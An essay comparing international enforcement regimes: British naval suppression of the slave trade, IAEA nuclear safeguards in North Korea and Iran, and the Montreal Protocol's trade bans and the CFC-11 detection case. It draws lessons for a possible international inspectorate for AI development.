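In 1845, Parliament authorised the seizure of Brazilian ships, and Britain agreed to suspend its right to search French ones. The legal objections to a forced search were much the same in both cases, but only France had a large navy. William Hutt, a member of Parliament who opposed the patrols, asked the Commons that year how Britons would feel if American or Russian warships had burnt or sunk British smugglers.

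Even the searches that France had agreed to did some diplomatic damage. Kaufmann and Pape argue that the quarrel over them helped to keep Britain and France apart for several years and pushed Britain towards Russia, a rival it would have preferred to avoid. They suggest that the tsar then misjudged how Britain would react to his moves against the Ottoman Empire, which contributed to the Crimean War. This chain of causes is long, and Britain and France had already fallen out over Egypt in 1840, but it shows why a foreign secretary might decide that pursuing French slavers was not worth the trouble.

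African rulers had the least protection. Under pressure from missionaries, Britain raided Lagos in 1851 to close the slaving port and install a more cooperative ruler, intervened again in 1853, and annexed Lagos in 1861. The raid had led to a colony, though British governments of the time generally tried to avoid acquiring them.

According to Kaufmann and Pape, the United States did almost nothing to keep slavers from using its flag until 1862. That year it signed a treaty that let each navy search the other's merchant ships and set up mixed courts to try the captured vessels. American governments had refused such terms for four decades. By then most of the slave states had left the Union, along with nearly all of their senators, and President Lincoln's government badly needed Britain to stay neutral in the civil war. Britain had not found a new way to compel the United States to sign.

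This left Cuba, a Spanish colony, as the last large market. Kaufmann and Pape write that it began to enforce its ban on imports in 1867 under British coercion. Pressing Cuba was riskier than pressing Brazil, since Britain had a war scare with Spain in 1853 and disputes with the United States over the island that decade. The Cuban trade outlasted the Brazilian one by more than ten years, and it ended only after the United States had stopped slavers from using its flag and abolished slavery at home. British pressure may still have been decisive, but the order of events makes it hard to give Britain all the credit.

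### What ended the trade

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that direct British efforts eliminated about 80 percent of the slave trade. They attribute the rest to independent French and American decisions to stop importing slaves. The figure depends heavily on how they classify Brazil and Cuba. Both countries' own governments closed their markets, but Kaufmann and Pape credit Britain because it had coerced them. The 80 percent is therefore the share that ended under British pressure, and some of it might have ended anyway.

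*The Long Campaign* (2025), by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, uses new archival data on the expansion of the Royal Navy's patrols to assess how far enforcement at sea reduced the slave trade and how far changes in demand did. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) summarises their results. At the peak, in the late 1840s and early 1850s, more than 14 percent of the Royal Navy was on anti-slavery patrol. The navy freed about 150,000 people over the whole campaign, but the patrols were at best modestly successful in reducing the trade. The big fall came when Brazil closed its market by law in 1850. By then nearly 80 percent of transatlantic slave voyages sailed under Brazilian or Portuguese flags, so the law removed most of the demand. Force still had an indirect effect, because the Aberdeen Act put pressure on Brazil to pass the law.

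A Brazilian law did more to suppress the trade than a seventh of the British navy, then the world's strongest. Captures at sea raised the price of the captives who did arrive, and so the profit on them. The abolitionist Thomas Fowell Buxton cited a customs officers' maxim that nobody can suppress an illicit trade whose profit exceeds 30 percent. The Brazilian government could avoid this problem by going after the dealers directly, since they lived in its cities, had to land their captives on its coast, and needed buyers. An internal memorandum by the justice minister, Eusébio, authorised police action against local traders, and British captains had no comparable authority on shore.

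The 1831 ban had failed even though Brazil's government had the same legal authority then. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* attributes the difference mainly to the strength of the Brazilian state. An 1834 reform had shifted power to the provinces, where rival groups fought over it, and there were five major provincial revolts between 1832 and 1838. Local planters and merchants increasingly controlled the militias, so the men responsible for enforcing the ban profited from breaking it. From 1837 Conservative governments took back control of local judges and built up the police. After they returned to office in 1848, they suppressed the last of the revolts, and tariff revenue paid for a navy that could run its own anti-slavery patrols.

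Brazilian interests had also changed. Many planters were deep in debt to the slave traders, most of whom were Portuguese, and the governing elite wanted Brazil to count among the modern states of Europe and the Americas. The historian Jeffrey Needell argues that the Conservatives gave up their long-term supply of slaves to protect the state they had built. He thinks a Liberal government in 1850 would probably have protested, failed to act, and ended up in armed conflict with Britain.

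| Period | British action | Brazilian government | Trade to Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–39 | Patrols under treaties | Weak, with repeated revolts | Grew |
| 1839–42 | Seizures and raids without consent | Regaining control of the provinces | Fell significantly |
| 1842–48 | Restraint, then seizures under the Aberdeen Act | More stable, but ineffective against the trade | Rose again |
| 1849–53 | Warships in Brazilian ports | Strong and centralised | Virtually ended |

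Force reduced the trade in 1839–42 but could not keep it down once British lawyers intervened. Lasting suppression came when Britain threatened a government able to carry out what it conceded. Settling the dispute would require a period in which a strong Brazilian government faced little British pressure, and the table has none. The nearest evidence is Eusébio's memorandum, which Needell and another historian, Leslie Bethell, take to show that Brazil had started closing the trade before British pressure intensified in January 1850. But Palmerston had already reinforced the squadron in 1849, so the memorandum cannot show what Brazil would have done if left alone. Bethell's cautious conclusion fits the record best. He holds that the navy at least greatly accelerated Brazil's suppression of the trade, whether or not it was the sole cause.

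### The cost of going first

Kaufmann and Pape call the campaign the most expensive international moral action in modern history. They estimate what it cost Britain in an average year from 1808 to 1867:

| Source of loss | Share of national income |
|---|---|
| Lost slave trade, including supplies to slave traders | 0.55% |
| Reduced exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24% |
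| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23% |
| Reduced exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to slave owners after emancipation | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Naval, legal and diplomatic work | 0.05% |
| Total as published | 1.78% |

The rows add up to 1.95 percent, somewhat more than the published total. Most are estimates of the business Britain lost by giving up slavery and the slave trade, which nobody can measure exactly. On either total, the naval, legal and diplomatic work made up less than 3 percent of the cost. Nearly all the rest came from Britain's decisions to leave the trade in 1807 and to free the slaves in its own colonies from 1833. About 5,000 Britons also died in the campaign, mostly from disease in the West Africa squadron.

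Giving up the slave trade was expensive for Britain because other countries continued it. According to Kaufmann and Pape, the British West Indies' sugar output shrank by almost a quarter in the 35 years after the 1807 ban, while rival slave economies more than tripled theirs. British colonies' share of the world's sugar production fell from 55 percent in 1805 to 15 percent in 1850. A country that adopts a rule before its rivals can lose business to them, and enforcing the rule on them is one way to limit the loss. The patrols cost Britain little compared with what it had already given up.

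But Kaufmann and Pape doubt that this motive drove the later campaign. By the late 1830s, fewer slaves for Cuba and Brazil meant higher sugar and coffee prices for British consumers, and the West Indian planters who would have gained had lost their political influence. Britain's sacrifice did not convince its rivals that it was acting in good faith. French newspapers regularly attacked its motives from 1840 to 1845, and many Americans suspected that the searches were meant to control ocean trade.

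Britain could make slave-grown sugar less profitable through import duties, without boarding ships. Until 1846 its duties favoured sugar from its own colonies, where labour was free after emancipation. This protection cost British consumers between £5 million and £5.5 million a year from 1835 to 1846, and free traders wanted it removed. Parliament voted in 1846 to equalise the duties. Demand for slave-grown sugar then rose, as did the slave trade, and British consumers were helping to fund the trade that the British navy was trying to stop.

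Support for the patrols was falling too. In 1848 a Commons committee chaired by Hutt recommended withdrawing the West African squadron. In March 1850 he moved that Britain end its slave-trade treaties and its naval operations on the African coast. The motion lost by 232 votes to 154, but it drew twice the support the idea had attracted in 1848. Liberals and Whigs voted 176 to 48 to continue, while Protectionists, the Conservatives who opposed free trade, voted 89 to 33 to stop.

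Gwee and Tan analysed the votes on ending the patrols and found that members supported the patrols mainly because they opposed the slave trade on principle. Kaufmann and Pape put more weight on electoral arithmetic. Protestants outside the Church of England, the core of the abolitionist movement, made up an estimated 21 percent of voters after 1832 and often held the balance between the parties. The two explanations are compatible, since a member could share these voters' convictions and also need their votes. The 1850 vote is a poor test of either explanation because Palmerston and the prime minister, Lord John Russell, had threatened to resign if they lost. A Liberal who doubted the patrols could still vote for them to save his government. If 40 of the majority had voted the other way, the motion to end the patrols would have passed about four months before Brazil's Council of State gave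 in.

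## Nuclear safeguards: inspectors who cannot compel

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Unlike the British officers who could board a slave ship over its captain's objections, its inspectors cannot enter a building unless the government that controls it lets them in. Many proposals for an international AI inspectorate use the IAEA as their model. Its longest disputes have been with North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons, and with Iran, which Israel and the United States have bombed.

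### The bargain of 1968

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It divides its members into two classes (Business Today, *Iran moves to fast track exit from Nuclear Non Proliferation Treaty*). The five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) could keep them but were supposed to work towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire any, in return for a share in civilian nuclear technology. A member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

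Inspections are unequal too. Treaty members without nuclear weapons must open all their nuclear material to the IAEA, while the five nuclear powers choose what to open. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, so they did not violate it by building nuclear weapons. The IAEA checks only particular items in those three countries, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

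### How inspectors check

A state first declares its nuclear material to the IAEA and supplies the design of each facility that handles it. Inspectors compare the design with the building, so that they know where material enters and leaves. The operator keeps accounts, which inspectors check by counting, weighing and sampling. For each period they work out how much material is unaccounted for:

unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

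Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of nuclear material, receives 300 kg, ships 350 kg and has 446 kg left at the end. Four kilograms are missing. Somebody may have taken them, or the scales may be slightly off. Measurement error becomes a serious problem at large plants. A plant that processed 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1 percent could not confidently account for 80 kg, enough for several bombs.

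Inspectors therefore also rely on seals, which show whether anyone has opened a container, and on cameras that run between visits. These can't stop a government from removing material, but they make it hard to do so unnoticed. The IAEA's glossary lists ways a state might try to hide the removal, such as falsifying records, installing dummy fuel assemblies, or borrowing material from another plant for the duration of an inspection.

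The IAEA's basic unit is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the time inspectors take to notice that this amount is missing should roughly match the time a state would need to turn it into bomb components. In the table, highly enriched uranium means uranium that is at least 20 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

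| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb components | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as pure compounds | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

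For the most dangerous materials, the goal is longer than the conversion time, so a state that had already built and tested everything else could have its components ready before the next monthly inspection. The goals are based on the assumption that other governments would still have time to respond, because the state would also need to transport the material and assemble the weapon.

Accounting can't reveal material that a state never declared. Iraq was an NPT member under regular inspection, but inspectors discovered the extent of its secret weapons programme only after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the IAEA's Board approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement under which a state declares much more of its nuclear industry and lets inspectors visit other locations at short notice. Where the protocol is in force, the IAEA can eventually reach a "broader conclusion"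 that a country has no undeclared nuclear activities. The EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, counted 75 states with this conclusion and 63 still under evaluation.

The inspectorate is fairly small for its task. According to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*, inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field at over 1,400 facilities in 2025, which averages about ten days per facility.

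### From a finding to a penalty

Inspectors report to the IAEA's Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. Thirteen seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and all IAEA members elect the other 22 for two-year terms (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). If the Board finds a state in non-compliance, the IAEA's statute requires it to report the finding to the United Nations Security Council. The Board can also cut off the IAEA's technical assistance, ask for equipment back and suspend the state's membership rights. These are mild forms of exclusion, and they have little effect on a government that has decided it wants a bomb.

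Only the UN Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force. A decision needs nine of fifteen votes and any of the five permanent members can veto it, so a violator with one of them on its side is unlikely to face either. The permanent members are the same five countries that the NPT allows to have nuclear weapons. Even when the Council agrees on sanctions, each government has to apply them itself.

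### North Korea, 1992–2006

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not admit inspectors until 1992. It told them it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single batch. The inspectors' samples indicated several batches, and therefore probably more plutonium. American satellite photographs also showed two sites that looked like hidden waste stores. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to both sites, and in March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

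The Board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April and reported it to the Security Council. The Council, with China abstaining, asked North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty but imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended the withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. A year later it unloaded its reactor's fuel in a way that destroyed evidence of past plutonium production. In response, the Board suspended all assistance except medical aid, and North Korea left the IAEA three days later.

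The United States considered bombing the reactor site, but a war could have killed huge numbers of people in South Korea. Instead, the two countries agreed in October 1994 that North Korea would freeze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors, and that IAEA inspectors would monitor the freeze. The freeze held for eight years. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, the fuel deliveries stopped, and that December North Korea expelled the inspectors. In January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served most of its notice period in 1993.

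The Board reported North Korea to the Council again in February 2003, and the Council again did nothing. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006. The first UN sanctions followed five days later, thirteen and a half years after the Board's original finding. The sanctions later became severe, but North Korea has tested five more weapons, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

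Inspectors in North Korea caught a discrepancy of grams within months of their first visit. In terms of the earlier deterrence condition, detection was likely but a penalty was unlikely, because China shielded the country and everyone feared a war. Payment delayed the plutonium programme for longer than any penalty did, though it evidently didn't end North Korea's interest in a bomb.

### Iran, 2002–2025

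An exiled opposition group exposed secret Iranian nuclear sites in 2002. Iran applied the Additional Protocol voluntarily from December 2003. It stopped in February 2006, so inspectors lost the access the protocol gave them in the same month that the Board referred Iran to the Security Council. Between 2006 and 2010 the Council passed six resolutions on Iran, four of which imposed or tightened sanctions. American and European restrictions on Iranian oil and banks did more economic damage than the UN sanctions.

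In 2015, Iran made a deal with Germany and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. In exchange for relief from sanctions, it agreed to limit uranium enrichment to 3.67 percent, well below the roughly 90 percent used in weapons, and to accept much closer monitoring. The IAEA (2025) put the cost of its extra inspections in Iran at €10.4 million a year, far less than the cost of a war.

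In 2018 the United States withdrew from the deal and reimposed its own sanctions, although the IAEA was still finding that Iran complied, as Wasil and colleagues recount. Iran had lost the promised reward while complying, so it had less reason to continue. It began breaking the limits in stages. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors, and it later enriched uranium to 60 percent.

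On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had failed for years to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. That September, Britain, France and Germany brought back the UN sanctions that the 2015 deal had lifted. A veto could not stop them, because under the deal, once a party complained, the sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them off. Russia and China tried to win a six-month delay but got only four votes, with nine against and two abstentions, according to Middle East Eye.

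The device got around the veto but could not make Russia and China cooperate. Russia has told the Council that the committee overseeing the sanctions ceased to exist in 2015. The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) reports that Russia's envoy promised in September 2026 not to let sanctions return "under any circumstances". Sanctions are probably doing Iran some harm anyway, but Russia and China, two of its most important partners, don't accept that the UN measures are in force.

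The Board took fifteen months to send its finding to the Security Council. The statute requires this step, as the sponsors of the referral concede in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), but members delayed it to give Iran time to cooperate. The Board voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions. Murphy judges in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) that the Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China can veto.

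### What inspectors could see in late 2026

The last good measurement of Iran's uranium dates from just before the first attack. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched up to 60 percent, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. At 60 percent, that amount contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Inspectors should verify such material every month, but by November 2026 they had not seen it for about seventeen months.

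| Period | What inspectors could reach in Iran |
|---|---|
| January 2016 – February 2021 | Declared facilities, centrifuge workshops, and other locations at short notice |
| February 2021 – 12 June 2025 | Declared facilities, including the enrichment plants |
| 13 June 2025 – 27 February 2026 | At first nothing; later 12 of the 13 undamaged facilities at least once, but no bombed ones |
| 28 February – November 2026 | The Bushehr nuclear power plant, in June and September |

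Cooperation partly recovered in the middle of this period. Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, but in September the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, reached an agreement with Iran in Cairo on how to resume inspections. Iran cancelled the agreement in November after a critical Board resolution, but it still let inspectors into most of the undamaged facilities. Those visits stopped after the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026.

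Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the two sides signed a memorandum on ending the war and Grossi announced that inspections would go ahead. The only inspection that followed was the September visit to Bushehr, a plant that burns low-enriched Russian fuel and is among the least worrying sites in Iran.

The IAEA uses commercial satellite images for the rest. Images from early 2026 showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but they couldn't show what the vehicles were carrying. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kg of the uranium enriched to 60 percent is still at one site. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), a research group in Washington, complained that the IAEA's June reports gave less detail on the uranium's whereabouts than Grossi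 had given in interviews, and nothing on several other places where it might be.

Inspectors have also never visited one of Iran's enrichment plants. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to go there on 13 June, the day the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

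### Whether force helped

The attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, which two decades of inspections and sanctions had not closed. Grossi reported in October 2026 that he had seen no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the bombed sites, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. Anyone who cares mainly about how quickly Iran could enrich more uranium can reasonably consider the attacks a success.

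The attacks clearly damaged verification. Inspectors knew the size of the stockpile to within a few kilograms on 12 June 2025 and lost track of it the next day. The second war ended the visits that had resumed after the first. Iran shares the blame, because it had restricted inspectors since 2021 and they have been available to return for months. But its government now has a new reason to refuse them. Its deputy foreign minister has ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war ends permanently and the United States meets Iran's conditions. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, argues that the IAEA cannot demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

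Iran has also accused the IAEA of helping the attackers. Grossi rejects this, and *UN nuclear chief says inspectors working in Iran* (Massoud, 2025) quotes him denying that an IAEA report could trigger military action. Even if the accusation is false, a list of declared sites is useful to anyone choosing targets, so other governments may conclude that openness is dangerous. Some Iranian lawmakers have proposed leaving the NPT, and one wrote on X that membership had not protected the country from attack, according to the Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*. Lawmakers were still debating withdrawal in November 2026.

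Force has helped inspectors elsewhere. After 1991 Iraq had to accept very intrusive inspections as a condition of the ceasefire, and inspectors dismantled most of what remained of its nuclear programme despite constant obstruction. But Iraq had lost a war and signed terms, whereas the fighting in Iran had produced no settlement that put inspectors back in the damaged plants. The fighting was also expensive for everyone. By June 2026 Iran was holding the Strait of Hormuz, the United States was blockading Iranian ports, and fuel prices were high worldwide, according to AP's *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026).

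### Why so few states have the bomb

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1975. There are nine today: the original five, three that never joined the NPT, and North Korea. South Africa built six weapons in secret, dismantled them, and joined the treaty in 1991. IAEA inspectors then checked its account of the program. Nobody has shown that any state built a bomb from material the IAEA was inspecting at the time.

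It is hard to say how much of this the safeguards achieved. Most countries have never seriously tried to get nuclear weapons, and Downs and colleagues warn against crediting a treaty with that kind of compliance. Alliances explain several of the harder cases. South Korea and Taiwan both worked towards weapons in the 1970s, but they depended on the United States for their defence, and it pressed them to stop. Japan and West Germany had the industry to build a bomb but also had American protection.

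Supplier controls slowed other countries' nuclear weapons programmes. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied, and the main exporting countries responded by agreeing on common restrictions. These did not stop Pakistan from assembling an enrichment programme using stolen designs and imported parts. The suppliers also weakened the restrictions in 2008 by exempting India, which had become a valuable customer and partner, even though it still had nuclear weapons and hadn't joined the NPT.

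Safeguards probably contributed most by making the other restraints easier to apply. A supplier can sell a reactor with less worry if inspectors will watch the fuel. A government that doesn't want a bomb can prove this to its neighbours, who then have less reason to want one themselves. A government that does want one has to build a second, hidden set of facilities, which takes longer and gives foreign intelligence services more to find. All of this slows proliferation without inspectors having to compel anyone, though it works less well against a government that is willing to be caught.

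### An "IAEA for AI"

In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI wrote that AI projects above some level of capability or compute would eventually need a body like the IAEA with the authority to inspect and audit them. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, spoke favourably of the idea the next month. Supporters usually want a threshold above which developers must declare their work, inspectors who check the declarations, and a board of governments that receives reports of violations.

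Wasil and colleagues give some reason to think that even weak inspectors are worth having. They compare the IAEA with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate and under which the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme. They also suggest sharing the benefits of safe AI with countries that join an AI agreement, as the IAEA does with civilian nuclear technology, and reserving some influence for the leading AI powers, as the IAEA's Board does for advanced nuclear states.

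Critics answer that AI has nothing like the 25 kg figure for uranium-235. That figure comes from physics and has needed little revision, whereas a compute threshold would need regular updates. The accounting would also work for only part of the system. Inspectors could count chips much as they count fuel rods, if they could find them, but a thief could copy model weights without changing the inventory. Sending the file abroad might take only hours, so monthly inspections would be much too slow.

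Inspectors would also need to see things that companies and governments want to hide. The United States rejected a proposed verification system for biological weapons partly to protect its companies' trade secrets, and a frontier AI developer's training methods are worth far more than most such secrets. After the bombing of Iran, a government might worry that declaring its data centres would give an enemy a list of targets.

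The most serious difficulty is that an AI inspectorate would have to start with the United States and China, where the leading developers are. NPT inspections fall mainly on states without nuclear weapons, so both countries are used to seeing other countries inspected on terms that they do not accept for themselves. Either could also veto any penalty that the Security Council proposed against it, whereas North Korea and Iran needed another country's support on the Council to escape punishment.

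The START treaties, under which the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces, may therefore be a better guide to relations between the two main AI powers. Each side let inspectors in because it wanted to see the other's weapons, but neither could keep the inspections going if the other refused. Russia stopped them in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the last of the treaties six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. The United States responded by revoking Russian inspectors' visas. Both governments said they would keep to the limits on warheads, but they could no longer send inspectors to check.

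## Ozone and money laundering: enforcement by exclusion from trade and finance

Unlike nuclear safeguards, two international regimes can shut rule-breakers out of markets without a decision by the UN Security Council. The 1987 Montreal Protocol phases out gases that damage the ozone layer, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), founded by the G7 in 1989, sets standards against money laundering. Both rely on this kind of exclusion, which Hathaway and Shapiro call outcasting. Both needed private firms to change their practices, although neither can send anyone to close a factory or a bank.

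### The ban on trade with non-parties

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, non-flammable gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which breaks down the ozone that absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. A country that gave up CFCs on its own would have paid for substitutes while other countries' emissions kept thinning the ozone above it. Its manufacturers might also have lost sales to foreign rivals or moved abroad.

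The negotiators therefore restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, parties have had to ban imports of the original controlled gases from non-parties since 1990, and exports to them since 1993. They also ban imports of listed products that contain the gases. The treaty allows for a much wider ban on goods made with the gases but not containing them, which could have covered a lot of electronics. Werksman (1996), in *Compliance and Transition*, reports that the parties decided in 1993 that this was not yet feasible.

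A state can escape the trade ban without joining the treaty if it submits its data and a meeting of the parties finds it in full compliance. The parties have added gases to the treaty over the years, and a state that hasn't accepted the controls on a particular gas counts as a non-party for that gas, so refusing an amendment exposes it to trade restrictions even if it has joined the treaty.

Barrett gives the trade ban much of the credit for the treaty's universal membership. The threat was credible because carrying it out did the members little harm. A country that stopped buying CFCs from outsiders also protected its own companies from competitors that hadn't borne the cost of the rules. But the parties never had to use the ban against a large economy that was determined to stay out, so nobody knows how well it would have worked. China and India stayed out at first, but joined in 1991 and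 1992, after the richer members had agreed to help fund developing countries' compliance.

The payments come from the Multilateral Fund, which the parties set up in 1990 with $240 million. It covers the agreed extra costs of compliance in developing countries, such as converting factories and training refrigerator mechanics, as Mint's *Kigali Amendment at 10* explains. These countries also have later deadlines. The Fund's work continues because in 2016 the parties extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), substitutes for CFCs that do not deplete ozone but do warm the climate.

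Donors have become less generous. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that the budget for 2024–2026 was a record $965 million and that the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, put the need for the next three years at $1.23 billion or more. In November 2026 the parties settled on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier funding, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*.

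### Russia misses the deadline

The 1987 Montreal Protocol left the parties to decide later how to deal with members that broke the rules. Under the procedure they adopted in 1992, a party or the secretariat can raise doubts about another party's compliance, and a party struggling to comply can report itself. A committee of ten parties looks for a friendly settlement and makes recommendations to the annual Meeting of the Parties. The meeting can offer help, issue a caution, or suspend a member's rights under the treaty, including its right to trade as a member.

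Russia was the hardest early case. It had inherited most of the Soviet CFC industry and was the main supplier to at least twenty countries in the region. It met its targets up to 1995 only because its CFC production had fallen when its economy collapsed. In May 1995 it admitted it would miss the final deadline of 1 January 1996, and it wanted up to five more years, financial help and no new limits on its exports. The committee treated the admission as a self-report, although Russia hadn't called it one.

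That December the Meeting of the Parties gave Russia no new deadline. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18* let Russia keep exporting to industrialised members of the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, provided it stopped them from reselling the gases elsewhere. Werksman takes this to imply a ban on sales to other industrialised countries, but he finds the wording vague enough to leave doubt about whether the meeting banned anything. Some developing countries had pushed for tighter limits. They stood to gain from punishing Russia because they were competing with it to sell CFCs to other developing countries, which could still legally use them.

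Russia, which could have vetoed the decision in the Security Council, objected and demanded a vote. The meeting adopted the decision "by consensus" anyway, on the theory that one objector can't block a consensus.

Werksman expected the funding to matter more than the trade limits. Russia was too industrialised to draw on the Multilateral Fund, so it turned to the Global Environment Facility (GEF), a separate international fund. The GEF paid in instalments, starting with an $8.6 million grant, and made the second instalment conditional on satisfactory answers to the committee's questions.

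Russia's consumption of CFCs, weighted by the damage each gas does to ozone, fell from 20,990 tonnes in 1995 to 12,345 in 1996, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision X/26*. In that 1998 decision, the parties continued the aid but warned that they would consider trade measures if Russia missed the deadlines it had now accepted. Donors had meanwhile agreed to pay the producers to close. *West to pay Russia to close down ozone depleting plants*, published by edie, reports that most of the money was to go to seven enterprises that could produce about 140,000 tonnes a year. They were paid only after confirmation that the plants had closed, according to edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances*, and the World Bank was to keep checking the sites for five years.

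Production ended in December 2000, almost five years after the treaty's deadline and about six months after the date in the buyout plan. The GEF put the cost at $0.20 per kilogram, which would come to about $28 million for 140,000 tonnes. Russia had made less than 17,000 tonnes of the main CFCs in 1996, so the donors were largely paying to close idle capacity. This was probably still worth doing, because the Worldwatch Institute reported that illegal imports into the European Union from Russia and Estonia in 1994 equalled the total that EU producers were allowed to make that year.

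### The CFC-11 violation

By 2010 every country was supposed to have stopped making CFC-11, a gas used mainly in insulating foam, and governments reported production close to zero. But *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) showed that since 2012 the amount in the air had been falling only half as fast as before. The paper estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 percent, probably because of secret production. Changes in air circulation could account for up to half of the apparent rise.

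Nobody had to enter a factory to work this out. CFC-11 has no natural source of any importance, and it lasts for decades, long enough for the winds to spread it through the whole atmosphere. A few remote stations can therefore measure the world total. Sunlight in the stratosphere destroys the gas at a fairly predictable rate, about one part in 57.5 each year in Montzka and colleagues' calculation. Emissions then follow from a simple sum:

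emissions = amount destroyed + change in the amount in the air

In 2016 the atmosphere held roughly 5.3 million tonnes of CFC-11, of which about 92,000 tonnes would break down in a year. The total was falling by only about 23,000 tonnes a year, so new emissions had to be about 69,000 tonnes a year. Montzka and colleagues' full model gives 67,000 for 2014–2016. A government can lower this estimate only by cutting its emissions, not by falsifying its production reports.

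The stations' readings gave some idea of where the CFC-11 was coming from. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by half, which suggested a source in the north, because the gas takes about a year to spread across the equator. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, autumn CFC-11 readings had begun to rise and fall with those of other industrial gases from eastern Asia.

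Identifying the country required monitoring stations closer to the source. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park et al., 2019) used readings from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. The concentration jumps when polluted air passes over a station, and a weather model can trace the air's path. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* puts the increase from eastern China at about 7,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2017, mainly from in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This was at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. The Environmental Investigation Agency had sent investigators to China in 2018, and they found widespread illegal use by foam makers in much the same area, according to the agency's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*.

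China's environment ministry disputed the atmospheric findings, according to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*, but it agreed to set up a monitoring network and to raise the penalties for producers. Its inspectors found only small amounts of illegal production. Emissions dropped sharply all the same. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, measured a fall of 26 percent in a single year. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021), from the American agency that runs many of the stations, gives these averages, in thousands of tonnes a year:

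| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2017 (world figure includes 2018) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

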